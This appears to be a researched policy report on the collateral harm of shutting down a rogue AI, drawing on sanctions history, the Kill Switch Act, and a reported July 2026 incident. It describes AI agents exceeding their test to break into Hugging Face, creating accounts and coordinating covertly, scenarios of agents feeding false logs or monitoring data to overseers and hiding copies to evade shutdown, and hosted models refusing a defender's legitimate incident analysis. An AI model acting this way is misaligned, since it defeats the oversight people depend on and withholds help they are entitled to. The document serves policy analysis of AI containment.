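# Civilian harm from measures to contain a rogue AI: lessons from economic sanctions

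## What containing a rogue AI means, and why it resembles sanctions

A rogue AI is an artificial intelligence system that acts outside the control of its developers and users and against their intentions. A containment measure is any step that stops such a system from running, spreading or communicating. These measures range from revoking a password to cutting off a whole region's electricity. Because AI systems run on data centres, networks and power lines that hospitals, banks and households also use, the larger measures could harm many people who have nothing to do with the AI.

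Economic sanctions raise a similar difficulty, because a government that restricts another country's trade or finance usually wants to put pressure on a few rulers, but much of the burden falls on everyone else. Researchers have studied that burden for decades and have tried to count the deaths. AI containment has no comparable record, since no government is known to have shut down a region's network or power to stop an AI. Any estimate of the harm therefore has to use evidence from other events, most obviously sanctions, power cuts and internet shutdowns.

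The need for an estimate became more pressing in 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had got into outside computer systems during tests. The US congressman Ted Lieu cites these incidents in *AI is already too powerful* (2026) as grounds for a legal power to switch models off. A local measure is probably enough for incidents of that size. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research institute RAND, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026) that a cut-off at one site is "probably technically trivial", but that a worldwide one would be almost impossible. A worldwide cut-off is hard partly because strong AI systems run across many computers at once, so there is "no single plug to pull", as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) puts it.

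### Loss of control and containment

Most of the technical literature uses the term "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, applies it to cases in which one or more general-purpose AI systems are no longer under anyone's control and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) quotes this definition and builds a response plan on it. If regaining control is impossible, no response will help, and the only useful work is to make such a situation less likely beforehand. If it is extremely costly, people can still act, but much of the cost may be the damage done by their own actions.

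An AI can be rogue without causing a loss of control in this strict sense. For example, an agent (an AI model that carries out tasks by itself through software) might copy itself to a server it isn't authorized to use. The agent would be rogue, but regaining control would be easy if an engineer could delete the copy the same afternoon.

Other definitions of loss of control use different thresholds. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, include any situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as people having "no clear path to regaining control", whether the AI undermined their control or they gave it up passively.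 Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the testing organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the definitions in use and found no agreement. They propose three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction.

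The wording matters because a definition written into law could also determine when officials may start cutting off access or services. Stix and colleagues worry that a vague definition encourages people to raise false alarms. A false alarm that leads to a revoked password wastes an hour of someone's time, but one that leads to a regional blackout exposes the public to all the harm of containment without protecting them from anything.

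In Gruetzemacher's plan, containment is the stage at which responders halt the incident by targeting whatever the AI needs to operate: data centres, networks, robots, factories and, last, power generation and distribution. Gruetzemacher orders these targets roughly from least to most collateral damage, and also sorts the measures into three severity classes by how much critical infrastructure they affect. If responders don't know which machines the AI is using, Gruetzemacher thinks indiscriminate disruption may be necessary.

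A contained AI may still exist, dormant or boxed in. Removing it is a separate stage, "threat neutralization", and Gruetzemacher argues that it must happen before anyone lifts the containment, because otherwise the incident starts again. Shutting down a network might take a day, but making sure that no copy of the AI survives on any attached device could take far longer, and the public would have restricted access or none in the meantime.

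### The ladder of responses

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examine whether US authorities could stop an escaped AI by cutting its electricity. They conclude that nobody could do so both quickly and lawfully. They arrange the possible responses on a six-rung ladder and identify the actor responsible for each. They do not list the bystanders, but one can infer who they are from how the systems operate.

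| Rung | Step | Who acts | Who else loses service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | The developer, or the firm that deploys the AI | Nobody |
| 2 | Revoking credentials; voluntary network disconnection | The developer or cloud provider | Staff and software that share the account or connection |
| 3 | Switching off the model | The developer | Every customer of that model |
| 4 | Closing the facility | The data centre operator | Every other tenant of the building, and the people those tenants serve |
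| 5 | Forced network disconnection | Transit providers, internet exchanges, the colocation operator | The other tenants, and possibly other networks that use the same routes |
| 6 | Cutting grid power | The utility, grid operator or government | Homes, firms and public services on the same lines |

Some actors on the fifth rung are little known outside the industry. A transit provider carries traffic between networks, an internet exchange is a place where many networks connect, and a colocation operator runs a building where different companies rent space.

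Responders move up a rung when a lower one fails, and Colgan and colleagues explain why each might fail. The AI may hide its activity from the monitors, or hold credentials that no human knows about. By the time the developer switches off the model, copies may be running on machines that belong to someone else. The data centre's operator may refuse to close it or be impossible to reach, and a court order takes time. To cut every network path, officials must contact many private companies, and missing even one path is a problem. On the last rung, cutting grid power, the facility may keep running on backup power, as happened in two recent events when data centres lost their connection to the grid.

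Their worked example shows how a fairly ordinary business arrangement could push responders to higher rungs. A mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospital systems and utilities, and creates new credentials for itself under the firm's own billing account. The second rung fails because nobody has a full list of the agent's access. The third fails because the licence gives the original developer no operational control over the adapted agent or the hardware. The agent also feeds the firm false logs. Responders are left with the building, its cables and its power supply, which other people may also be using.

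Higher levels of intervention generally affect more bystanders, and Colgan and colleagues call cutting the power the "least precise and costliest" response. But the level is a poor measure of harm, because collateral damage depends on how broad the action is. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, point out that every level has narrow and broad versions. A network operator can block one address or many, and an infrastructure operator can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre. Disconnecting a remote data centre with a single tenant and its own power line might inconvenience almost nobody outside the company, even though it is an intervention at the highest level.

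Switching off a popular model, by contrast, is a measure of middling severity that affects a huge number of people. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic disabled both for every customer, Americans included, and said it had to do so to ensure compliance, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). The company objected that the government was recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Its other models stayed available, which must have reduced the disruption. The Commerce Department later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026).

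The episode is a real example of the third rung, although it did not involve a rogue AI. By Anthropic's account, the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way for users to get around the model's safeguards. The cut went well beyond the group that the order named. Lieu describes the order as a "blunt trade instrument" with no graduated options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

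### Shared infrastructure

Shared infrastructure means the data centres, networks, power and payment systems that both the AI and the public depend on. For example, a hospital might keep its patient records and appointment book on rented machines in a commercial data centre, while an AI agent rents machines in the same building under a valid account and pays on time. The operator would see both as customers.

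If the operator knows which account is the agent's, closing it doesn't affect the hospital. If the agent has opened more accounts under other names, the operator has to guess which ones to close, and a more cautious operator will shut down more of the building. Closing the whole site cuts off access to records for doctors treating patients that night. Cutting the site's network connection has much the same effect, because the records survive but the hospital cannot reach them. Cutting grid power could be worst of all, because the data centre's generators would keep the agent running while houses on the same line lost power.

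Leaving the agent alone isn't safe either. In the scenario that Colgan and colleagues describe, the agent has broken into hospitals, among other organisations, so a hospital might be in danger from both the AI and the effort to stop it.

The hospital may also depend on AI directly. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, write that AI is becoming essential to managing the US power grid, transport and communications, and that AI in turn needs data centres, power, water and telecommunications. In 2024 they had warned about how much of daily life depends on a few cloud companies, and they see several large outages as confirmation. They expect AI to displace human labour gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in when a system stops. If they are right, switching off a model could disrupt a water utility even if its pumps and electricity supply were left alone.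 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives energy grids, financial systems and cloud platforms as examples of critical settings where a loss of control could be more severe. These settings also have the most bystanders whom containment could harm.

### The vocabulary and history of sanctions

Sanctions officials have long worked with systems that a target shares with the public, and they have terms for most of the problems that arise. Comprehensive sanctions restrict nearly all trade or finance with a whole country, while targeted sanctions restrict named people, firms or goods.

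Suppose a government uses sanctions to punish a general who controls a foreign port. Officially naming the general as a target is called a designation. A rule that still lets ships carrying food dock there is an exemption, or carve-out. A shipping company may stay away anyway because its lawyers cannot tell who receives the harbour fees. This is overcompliance, which means refusing lawful business for fear of breaking a ban. The general may also decide which merchants can import food under the exemption and take a share of their profits. This is elite capture, in which powerful insiders escape the burden of a restriction or profit from its exemptions. If people in the port city die from lack of food or medicine, researchers will try to estimate the excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without the sanctions.

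In the early 1990s the United Nations Security Council imposed comprehensive sanctions on Iraq (1990), Yugoslavia (1992) and Haiti (1994). The embargo on Iraq in particular turned many diplomats against the method, and governments began designing narrower sanctions. Switzerland hosted expert meetings at Interlaken in 1998 and 1999 on freezing the assets of named people. Germany followed with talks on arms embargoes and travel bans, and Sweden with talks on how to carry out such measures. The Council was already changing its practice. In 1999 it froze the funds of the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan, without banning trade with the country. The move to targeted sanctions was never complete. The US embargo on Cuba, which dates from the early 1960s, continued throughout. UN measures against North Korea started in 2006 with weapons, luxury goods and the assets of people tied to the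 weapons programmes, and by the end of 2017 they covered most of what the country exported. Targeted sanctions can widen step by step when the target does not give way, much as responders to a rogue AI move up the ladder of containment measures when a lower rung fails.

### The comparison in its simplest form

Sanctions and AI containment both try to reach a target by restricting a system that many people depend on, though few of those people have any control over the target. A family in the port city needs the port but has no say over what the general does. The hospital likewise needs the data centre but can't remove the AI agent running on the next rack.

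Much of the vocabulary of sanctions also applies to containing a rogue AI. An order that names one account or building works like a designation, and keeping a hospital connected while the rest of the site is shut off is an exemption. A cloud company that dropped every customer with an unusual AI workload for fear of a penalty would be overcomplying. Anthropic came close to overcomplying when it cut off its American customers along with the foreign ones, though it may have had no quick way to tell them apart.

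## Stopping an AI at a known site: the OpenAI escape of July 2026 and the US kill-switch bill

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were looking for answers to ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill that OpenAI had set them. They count as a rogue AI because nobody had told them to attack another company. The two companies had to work out how to stop them, and nobody has reported harm to the public from the companies' measures. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because the agents ran on research machines that OpenAI controlled and that served no customers.

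### What the two companies shut off

Hugging Face acted first, before anyone knew whose agents they were. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the main intrusion to 11–13 July. By 16 July, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had closed the weak points in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the credentials that the agents had reached. It had also begun replacing other credentials as a precaution and advised users to replace their access tokens. These steps protected Hugging Face but did not affect the agents' home environment, and on 19 July agents were still gaining access to new parts of OpenAI's research network.

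OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. On 27 June an alert led its responders to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to halt it. On 4 July the agents overloaded and crashed an internal server that supplied software packages. OpenAI took the server offline the next day and revoked the agents' credentials. It restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents in those tests later attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had lifted the containment before removing the AI, the mistake that Gruetzemacher's plan warns against. The OpenAI leaders running the response did not yet realise that agents in separate tests had been working together, so they treated the problem as a damaged server and repaired it.

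On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI then widened its shutdown in steps.

| Date | Who acted | What they shut off |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July | OpenAI | One internal software server and the agents' credentials |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face | The weak points in its dataset processing and the credentials the agents had reached |
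| 20 July | OpenAI | The ExploitGym test, 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, 311 repositories they used for messages and, at first, all outbound network access from the affected research environment |
| By 23 July | OpenAI | All known work that used the main model's family |
| 25 July | OpenAI | All training and use of the main model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI | One more version from the same family, which responders had found in the meantime |

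OpenAI needed nine days from 20 July to find and stop the versions of the model it knows about. It was searching its own machines, with full access and help from the security company CrowdStrike. A firm that rents a few racks in someone else's building would know less about what was running where, and an AI that was trying to hide would presumably take even longer to find.

The research shutdown outlasted the emergency by weeks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, describes a pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models the company planned to release. At that point, its largest planned run was still on hold and some other research was slowly resuming. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed the release of its next model, Astra. These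 measures mostly affected OpenAI itself, although customers who wanted Astra had to wait.

The attack affected outsiders more than the response did. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face told its users that the only customer assets the agents reached there were five datasets of solutions to hacking tests, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. An updated statement from OpenAI (2026) lists four accounts that the agents accessed, each on a different outside service. The agents used one as a relay and one for storage, and only read the contents of the other two. The relay appears to have been a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone on the internet. Modal's own platform was unharmed.

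Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It apologised for "any disruption" but did not describe an outage. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or the availability of its products. These two companies had the most to lose from reports of greater harm, but CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's key findings, and a serious outage at either company would have been hard to hide from users.

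OpenAI thinks the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. After the most severe alerts, it now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It eventually wants to fully automate shutdowns for severe problems. Pausing by default is sensible in a research cluster, but in a service that hospitals use, half an hour is very little time to warn anyone.

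### Why Hugging Face used a Chinese model

Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 recorded actions. It used AI models for this, starting with American ones that it reached over the internet. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". The analysis involved submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards, which could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, blocked these requests.

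Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. The company finished in hours work that it says would usually take days. The switch attracted even more attention than the attack, according to Fortune (2026), but the model's nationality seems to have mattered little. Hugging Face had tried American models first, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) stresses. GLM-5.2 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it, so no provider could block the requests. Running the model in-house also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, from leaving the company. Hugging Face said it wasn't arguing against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident.

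In sanctions terms, the safeguards worked as a ban with no exemption for the people it was supposed to protect. OpenAI later granted a kind of exemption by adding Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which lets approved defenders use its models for security work. Hugging Face had already contained the intrusion by then.

A containment measure could leave defenders in the same position, because shutting down one model may cut off people who are trying to stop another. The Commerce Department's order had kept Fable offline until shortly before the attack on Hugging Face. If the attack had come a few weeks earlier, a security team that relied on Fable could not have used it at all.

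### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two members of the US House of Representatives, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that the draft is dated 13 July. The drafters therefore cannot have had the incident in mind, which helps explain why the bill fits it badly.

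The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that offer a very large AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A system counts as very large if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down completely. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules through its cybersecurity agency.

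The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order a company to use these capabilities, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would not need a judge's approval, but would have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- The AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The AI does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
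- The AI hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The last kind is far broader than the definitions of loss of control in the technical literature, because it has no threshold for harm or for the difficulty of regaining control. Read literally, it could cover a customer-service agent that started giving refunds to raise its satisfaction scores. The order would still have to be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, which should rule out a national shutdown in such a case.

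In another respect the trigger is narrow, because the incident must already have happened. The Secretary might be unable to act against an AI that was clearly preparing an attack but had not yet done anything on the list. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the announcement from Lieu's office, quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describing the power as one to act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But the bill mentions credible risk only in the part about the capabilities that companies might have to maintain.

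All four kinds of incident also exclude red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a model's flaws) and other structured testing. The July agents were taking a structured test when they attacked Hugging Face, so the Secretary probably could not have issued an order against them. A government lawyer might argue that the test ended at the edge of OpenAI's network. Lieu and Moran nonetheless present the incident as one of the problems their bill addresses.

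#### Review of an order

A company would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and the petition would count as denied if the Secretary did not respond. If the company petitioned at the last moment, its model could be off for a week before the petition was decided. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days after it was issued.

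The bill gives these rights only to the company. A clinic that had built its appointment system on the model could not petition or seek review, even if it had lost more than the company. Orders also do not expire after a set time. The Secretary would have to report to Congress on the incident, the actions ordered and the company involved, but the report would not have to include a count of the people who lost service.

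#### Hospitals and other dependent users

The bill does not contain the word "hospital". Its closest thing to protection is in the rulemaking section, which requires the department to consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The department must also consider graduated responses, starting with slowing a model down and including moving a dependent operation to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

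That last option could prevent a lot of harm. If a hospital's software could fall back on last year's model within a few minutes, its staff might hardly notice the shutdown. But the bill only requires the department to consider this option. The section on emergency orders has no equivalent duty. It requires an order to be proportionate to the incident but makes no reference to the harm the shutdown itself would do. Companies would have to notify users "to the extent practicable" of the order and how it might affect them. An early enough warning would be useful, but it would protect users much less than an exemption would.

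The penalties could encourage overcompliance. A company that failed to carry out an order could owe up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations, according to Roll Call (2026). The bill has no penalty for switching off more than the order required. Anthropic's worldwide cut-off in June illustrates this risk. The company could not verify its users' nationality at scale, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Under the bill, a company that could not quickly separate a dangerous account from a hospital's would have a strong financial reason to close both.

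#### Reach and status

The bill as written does not cover open-weight models. In an article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office republished, Lieu calls them "a difficult problem" because developers cannot fix a model after releasing it. For example, an American order to Z.ai would not have switched off the copy of GLM-5.2 that Hugging Face was running. That was good for Hugging Face, but such an order also would not switch off a copy that had gone rogue on a rented server.

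Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill in 2026, but there is no sign that either chamber had voted on it by early December. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Who decides, and what gets switched off

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) make a more basic criticism of kill-switch proposals in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published on the legal site Lawfare in October. They argue that it remains dangerously unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. They acknowledge why lawmakers want to act. After the summer's incidents, six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development to pause.

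The Kill Switch Act clearly gives the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would determine that an incident had occurred, issue the order and rule on the company's petition against it. The Secretary would have to consult other officials, but none would have a veto. This concentration of power is risky for bystanders mainly because one official's mistake could stand for days.

It is much less clear what would be shut off. In response to the same incident, the Secretary could suspend one account, which might inconvenience a single firm, or stop a model for everyone who uses it, which could affect millions of people. The main legal limit on that choice is the bill's requirement that the response be proportionate to the incident, so a serious incident could justify a broad shutdown even where a narrow one would be enough.

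Supporters made their main case in July, before Klaassen and Frazier's article, but they addressed some of the same issues. Lieu and Moran say the graduated framework would match the government's tools to the severity of an incident. Lieu also argues that the government needs a clear authority and process, and points out that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" in June. According to Small Wars Journal, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein drew a similar lesson from that episode: the government already has enormous power over frontier AI, but there is no coherent standard for when to use it.

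This is probably the best argument for the bill. A government that feels threatened will look for a way to shut a model down, whether or not Congress has provided one. An order under the Act would come with a proportionality rule, a duty to notify users and a timetable for review, whereas the June order had no framework designed for the purpose. But governments may use a power more often if it is easy to use. Whether bystanders would be better off depends on how many additional shutdowns the law would cause, and nobody can know that yet.

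Some of the other arguments for the bill are weaker. The sponsors cite a poll in which 86% of voters favoured requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability, but a voter can want companies to have an off switch without wanting a cabinet secretary to control it. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compares the bill to a car's brakes and expects that developers who can stop their agents will be able to sell them in "higher-stakes markets". If he is right, the switch would lead more hospitals and utilities to depend on these models, and using it would then do more harm.

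A Washington Examiner opinion article opposing the mandate, *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), argues that it would create the danger it is meant to prevent. A more modest version of this claim is plausible. A mechanism that can turn off a widely used model is an attractive target, and intruders who gained control of it could cut off the model's users whenever they chose.

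### Cutting the power to one data centre

A shutdown order to an AI company is useless if the company no longer controls the machines running its model. Colgan and colleagues consider cutting the power in that case. They set aside the most extreme emergencies, in which officials might ignore legal obstacles. They argue that a power cut-off is most likely to be wanted when a moderately dangerous system is running on identifiable hardware but no developer can stop the software.

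Colgan and colleagues give the example of a licensed agent on leased machines that breaks into hospitals and utilities, extracts payments disguised as consulting fees, and adapts faster than the defenders. The Kill Switch Act might do little in this case, because the original developer could receive an order but not carry it out, and the firm that operates the agent may well earn less than the $500 million threshold. More generally, Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

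#### Ways a power cut-off could fail

Colgan and colleagues identify five reasons an order to cut power could fail, including the difficulty of finding the hardware, backup power at the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

An agent can be hard to locate because running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the sites where it could run are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the famous training centres. It might also use machines outside the United States, where an American order has no force. If officials get the location wrong, they black out a building full of uninvolved businesses while the AI keeps running elsewhere. Finding the right location helps only if the agent stays there. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves on other machines, but accept that some agents seem able to.

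The legal obstacles would cause delay. If private firms refuse to act, the realistic route is through the courts, and Colgan and colleagues regard the grid as "at best a weak backstop". Delay would let the agent do more damage but also give the other tenants some time to prepare. A judge could ask who else was in the building, which a hurried official might forget to do.

People may also disagree about whether the situation is bad enough to justify a shutdown. A capable AI could exploit this by deceiving or pressuring the people who would order the shutdown, or by feeding them false monitoring data. Colgan and colleagues warn that if several safeguards failed together, it might look like bad luck even though the AI had arranged it. Officials who cannot trust their monitoring may also shut down more than necessary as a precaution, which could harm bystanders.

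#### Backup power

Colgan and colleagues cite recent events as evidence that backup power can defeat a grid cut-off, and they may mean two disturbances near Washington. In July 2026 lights flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago when data-centre demand suddenly dropped off the regional grid, which 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* attributes to a data centre disconnecting. ZURB, a design company with little authority on electricity, reports that a power line went down and that data centres using 3.1 gigawatts switched to backup within about 30 seconds, twice the load that switched in a similar event in 2024. Its figures are best treated as rough, but it is clear enough that the data centres kept running through a disturbance that affected homes.

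Backup generators can run for a long time. In another incident in July, diesel generators powered a small off-grid data centre in Virginia for 24 hours while its gas turbines were out of action, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026). The neighbours, whose air was already bad, were exposed to diesel fumes as well. Axios also cites a count of 12 planned projects that would use on-site power as their main supply, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. Disconnecting those sites from the grid might not affect an AI running there.

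#### The other tenants

In a shared building, the generators normally supply all the tenants. After a grid cut-off, the rogue agent and a hospital's records system would both run until the fuel ran out. Stopping the agent sooner would require shutting down the generators as well, with the operator's help or by force.

An operator that is willing to help can usually switch off the circuits that feed one customer's racks and leave the rest of the building on. A grid cut-off therefore adds little when the operator cooperates. If the operator refuses, a cut-off may do nothing for a day or more. Tenants with poor backup power could lose electricity long before the agent did.

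The innocent tenants could use the hours on generators to copy their data or move to another site, but they would need to know that the generators were about to stop. The notice requirement in the Kill Switch Act would not help them, because it covers the AI model's operators and users. A hospital that only rented space in the same building would be neither.

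## Plans to shut down networks and power grids

Cutting the power to one data centre works only if the AI is running there and nowhere else. If it had copied itself to machines in many countries, governments would have to consider much broader measures that would affect far more bystanders.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an off switch works only if people notice the danger in time, trace it to parts they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. An engineer can often meet all three conditions for one machine in a known building, but a government that shut down a continent's networks might well create a greater hazard.

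### Vermeer's three last resorts

The most detailed public study of worldwide measures is *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), which RAND published in November 2025. Vermeer considers three options that could have worldwide reach and that the United States might be able to carry out alone at short notice: a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and AI tools that fight the rogue AI. Vermeer assumes that the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and that officials already know it is an imminent and catastrophic threat. Vermeer does not estimate how many people any of the options would kill.

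#### A nuclear electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear warhead detonated in space produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can induce damaging voltages in electronics on the ground. Used against a rogue AI, the pulse would be meant to destroy the computers, power supply and communications that the AI depends on, but people in the area depend on them too. *High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that a pulse could shut down power plants and cellular networks. A hospital might lose grid power, phones and some of its equipment at once.

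Vermeer doubts that the pulse would reliably destroy the AI. Ordinary building materials weaken it, and the main targets, large computing facilities, may be especially well shielded. Power lines are probably easier to damage. The pulse might therefore black out homes over a wide area while the AI's processors survived and ran on backup power. Vermeer sees no practical way to find out without causing a pulse.

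One detonation would also strongly affect only a fairly small area. Vermeer roughly estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations. Other nuclear powers might mistake these for a first strike and retaliate. If part of the AI survived, the pulses would have crippled the computers and communications people needed to fight it. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be a viable option, and that cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better where officials can identify the targets.

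#### A global internet shutdown

The aim of shutting down the internet would be to stop the AI from copying itself further and its copies from working together. Vermeer lists other things that depend on the internet, including industrial control systems, finance, public safety, traffic control and military functions. Vermeer expects a shutdown without preparation to cause massive economic harm and significant harm to people's well-being. The severity would depend on which functions failed and for how long.

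The internet has few central points of failure, if any. Shutting it down would require many organisations in many countries to act almost at once, and Vermeer thinks physically disconnecting all of it in time would be impossible. A partial shutdown is more feasible, but it might affect the public more than the AI. Parts of the internet exist to make it convenient for people, and a capable AI might do without them or find other routes, so a hospital could be offline while copies of the AI could still communicate with each other.

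Even after a successful shutdown, people would have to remove the AI from every infected machine without the internet to organise the work. Gruetzemacher is a little more hopeful, pointing out that even a partial shutdown can disrupt an AI, but expects the AI to keep spreading after one.

#### AI tools that fight the rogue AI

Vermeer discusses two kinds of tool. "Digital vermin", an idea from the RAND researcher Edward Geist, would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer AI" would search for the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two options and would damage infrastructure less.

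The tools would still run on other people's computers, so digital vermin could slow down or crash a hospital's machines along with the AI's. Vermeer would ideally give the vermin a kill switch for use after the crisis, but treats it as optional because the rogue AI might find and exploit it and recovery might be a secondary concern. That is hard to accept from a bystander's point of view, because without a kill switch the vermin could go on clogging computers long after the rogue AI was gone.

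A hunter/killer AI would have to be strong enough to beat the rogue AI and remain under human control, and Vermeer suspects that it may be impossible to have both. Its main advantage is that its makers could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find processing power wherever it could. Vermeer called these tools highly speculative in 2025. The hacking ability they need is less speculative now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, but the break-in also suggests that such a tool might be hard to control.

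Vermeer suggests that a government could combine the options, starting with AI tools and keeping the pulse as a last resort, but warns that even the combination might fail. Vermeer sees more promise in planning with other countries before a crisis, because many governments could then take local and national measures at the same time. This would probably also harm bystanders less, since a local measure can leave more of the surrounding systems running.

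### Gruetzemacher's three classes of containment

A plan by Gruetzemacher, who peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, covers measures at every scale, from a single server to the power grid. It has three severity classes, and within each class the measures depend on whether an AI is deliberately resisting control or people have lost control by accident, for example because many AI agents are reacting to one another too fast for anyone to follow.

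| Class | Interference with critical infrastructure | If an AI is resisting control | If the loss of control is accidental |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or none; at most one facility | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, deploying an opposing AI | Automatic kill switches, closed environments, steps that need a person's approval |
| 1 | Substantial restrictions | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying the AI computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks |
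| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting cross-border links |

Even Class 0 includes closing an entire data centre, which would cut off its other tenants. The next step up may be much larger. Gruetzemacher thinks an AI that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread to many, so closing two or three would rarely be enough.

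#### Automatic circuit-breakers and authorised escalation

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which are set up in advance and automatically cut a connection when activity passes a safe limit. US stock markets have a similar mechanism that halts trading when prices fall too quickly, and nuclear reactors have one that shuts them down. Once the circuit-breaker has separated the systems that were escalating each other's activity, the problem should stop, and operators can restore service fairly soon.

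An AI that is resisting would adapt, so Gruetzemacher recommends escalation instead. Officials would choose each step deliberately, with more severe steps needing approval from more senior people, and would keep each restriction until they had verified that the AI was no longer a threat. Gruetzemacher argues that installing circuit-breakers is politically feasible now, whereas preparing for escalation would require legal authority at the level of national security.

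These approaches would harm bystanders in different ways. A circuit-breaker trips before anyone can check who is using the connection, but the outage should be short. During an escalation, someone might have time to point out that a hospital uses the connection, but the restrictions could last for months. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that hides parts of itself on consumer devices and restarts when the news suggests that restrictions are easing. The only sure protection Gruetzemacher offers against this is to keep some restrictions indefinitely, perhaps until people have replaced the affected equipment.

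A wrong choice between the two could therefore be harmful, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the plan doesn't explain how responders would tell an accident from an adversary. Gruetzemacher also wants circuit-breakers to disconnect by default if anything compromises them. This is safer if an AI is responsible, but an ordinary fault could then cut off the public for no reason.

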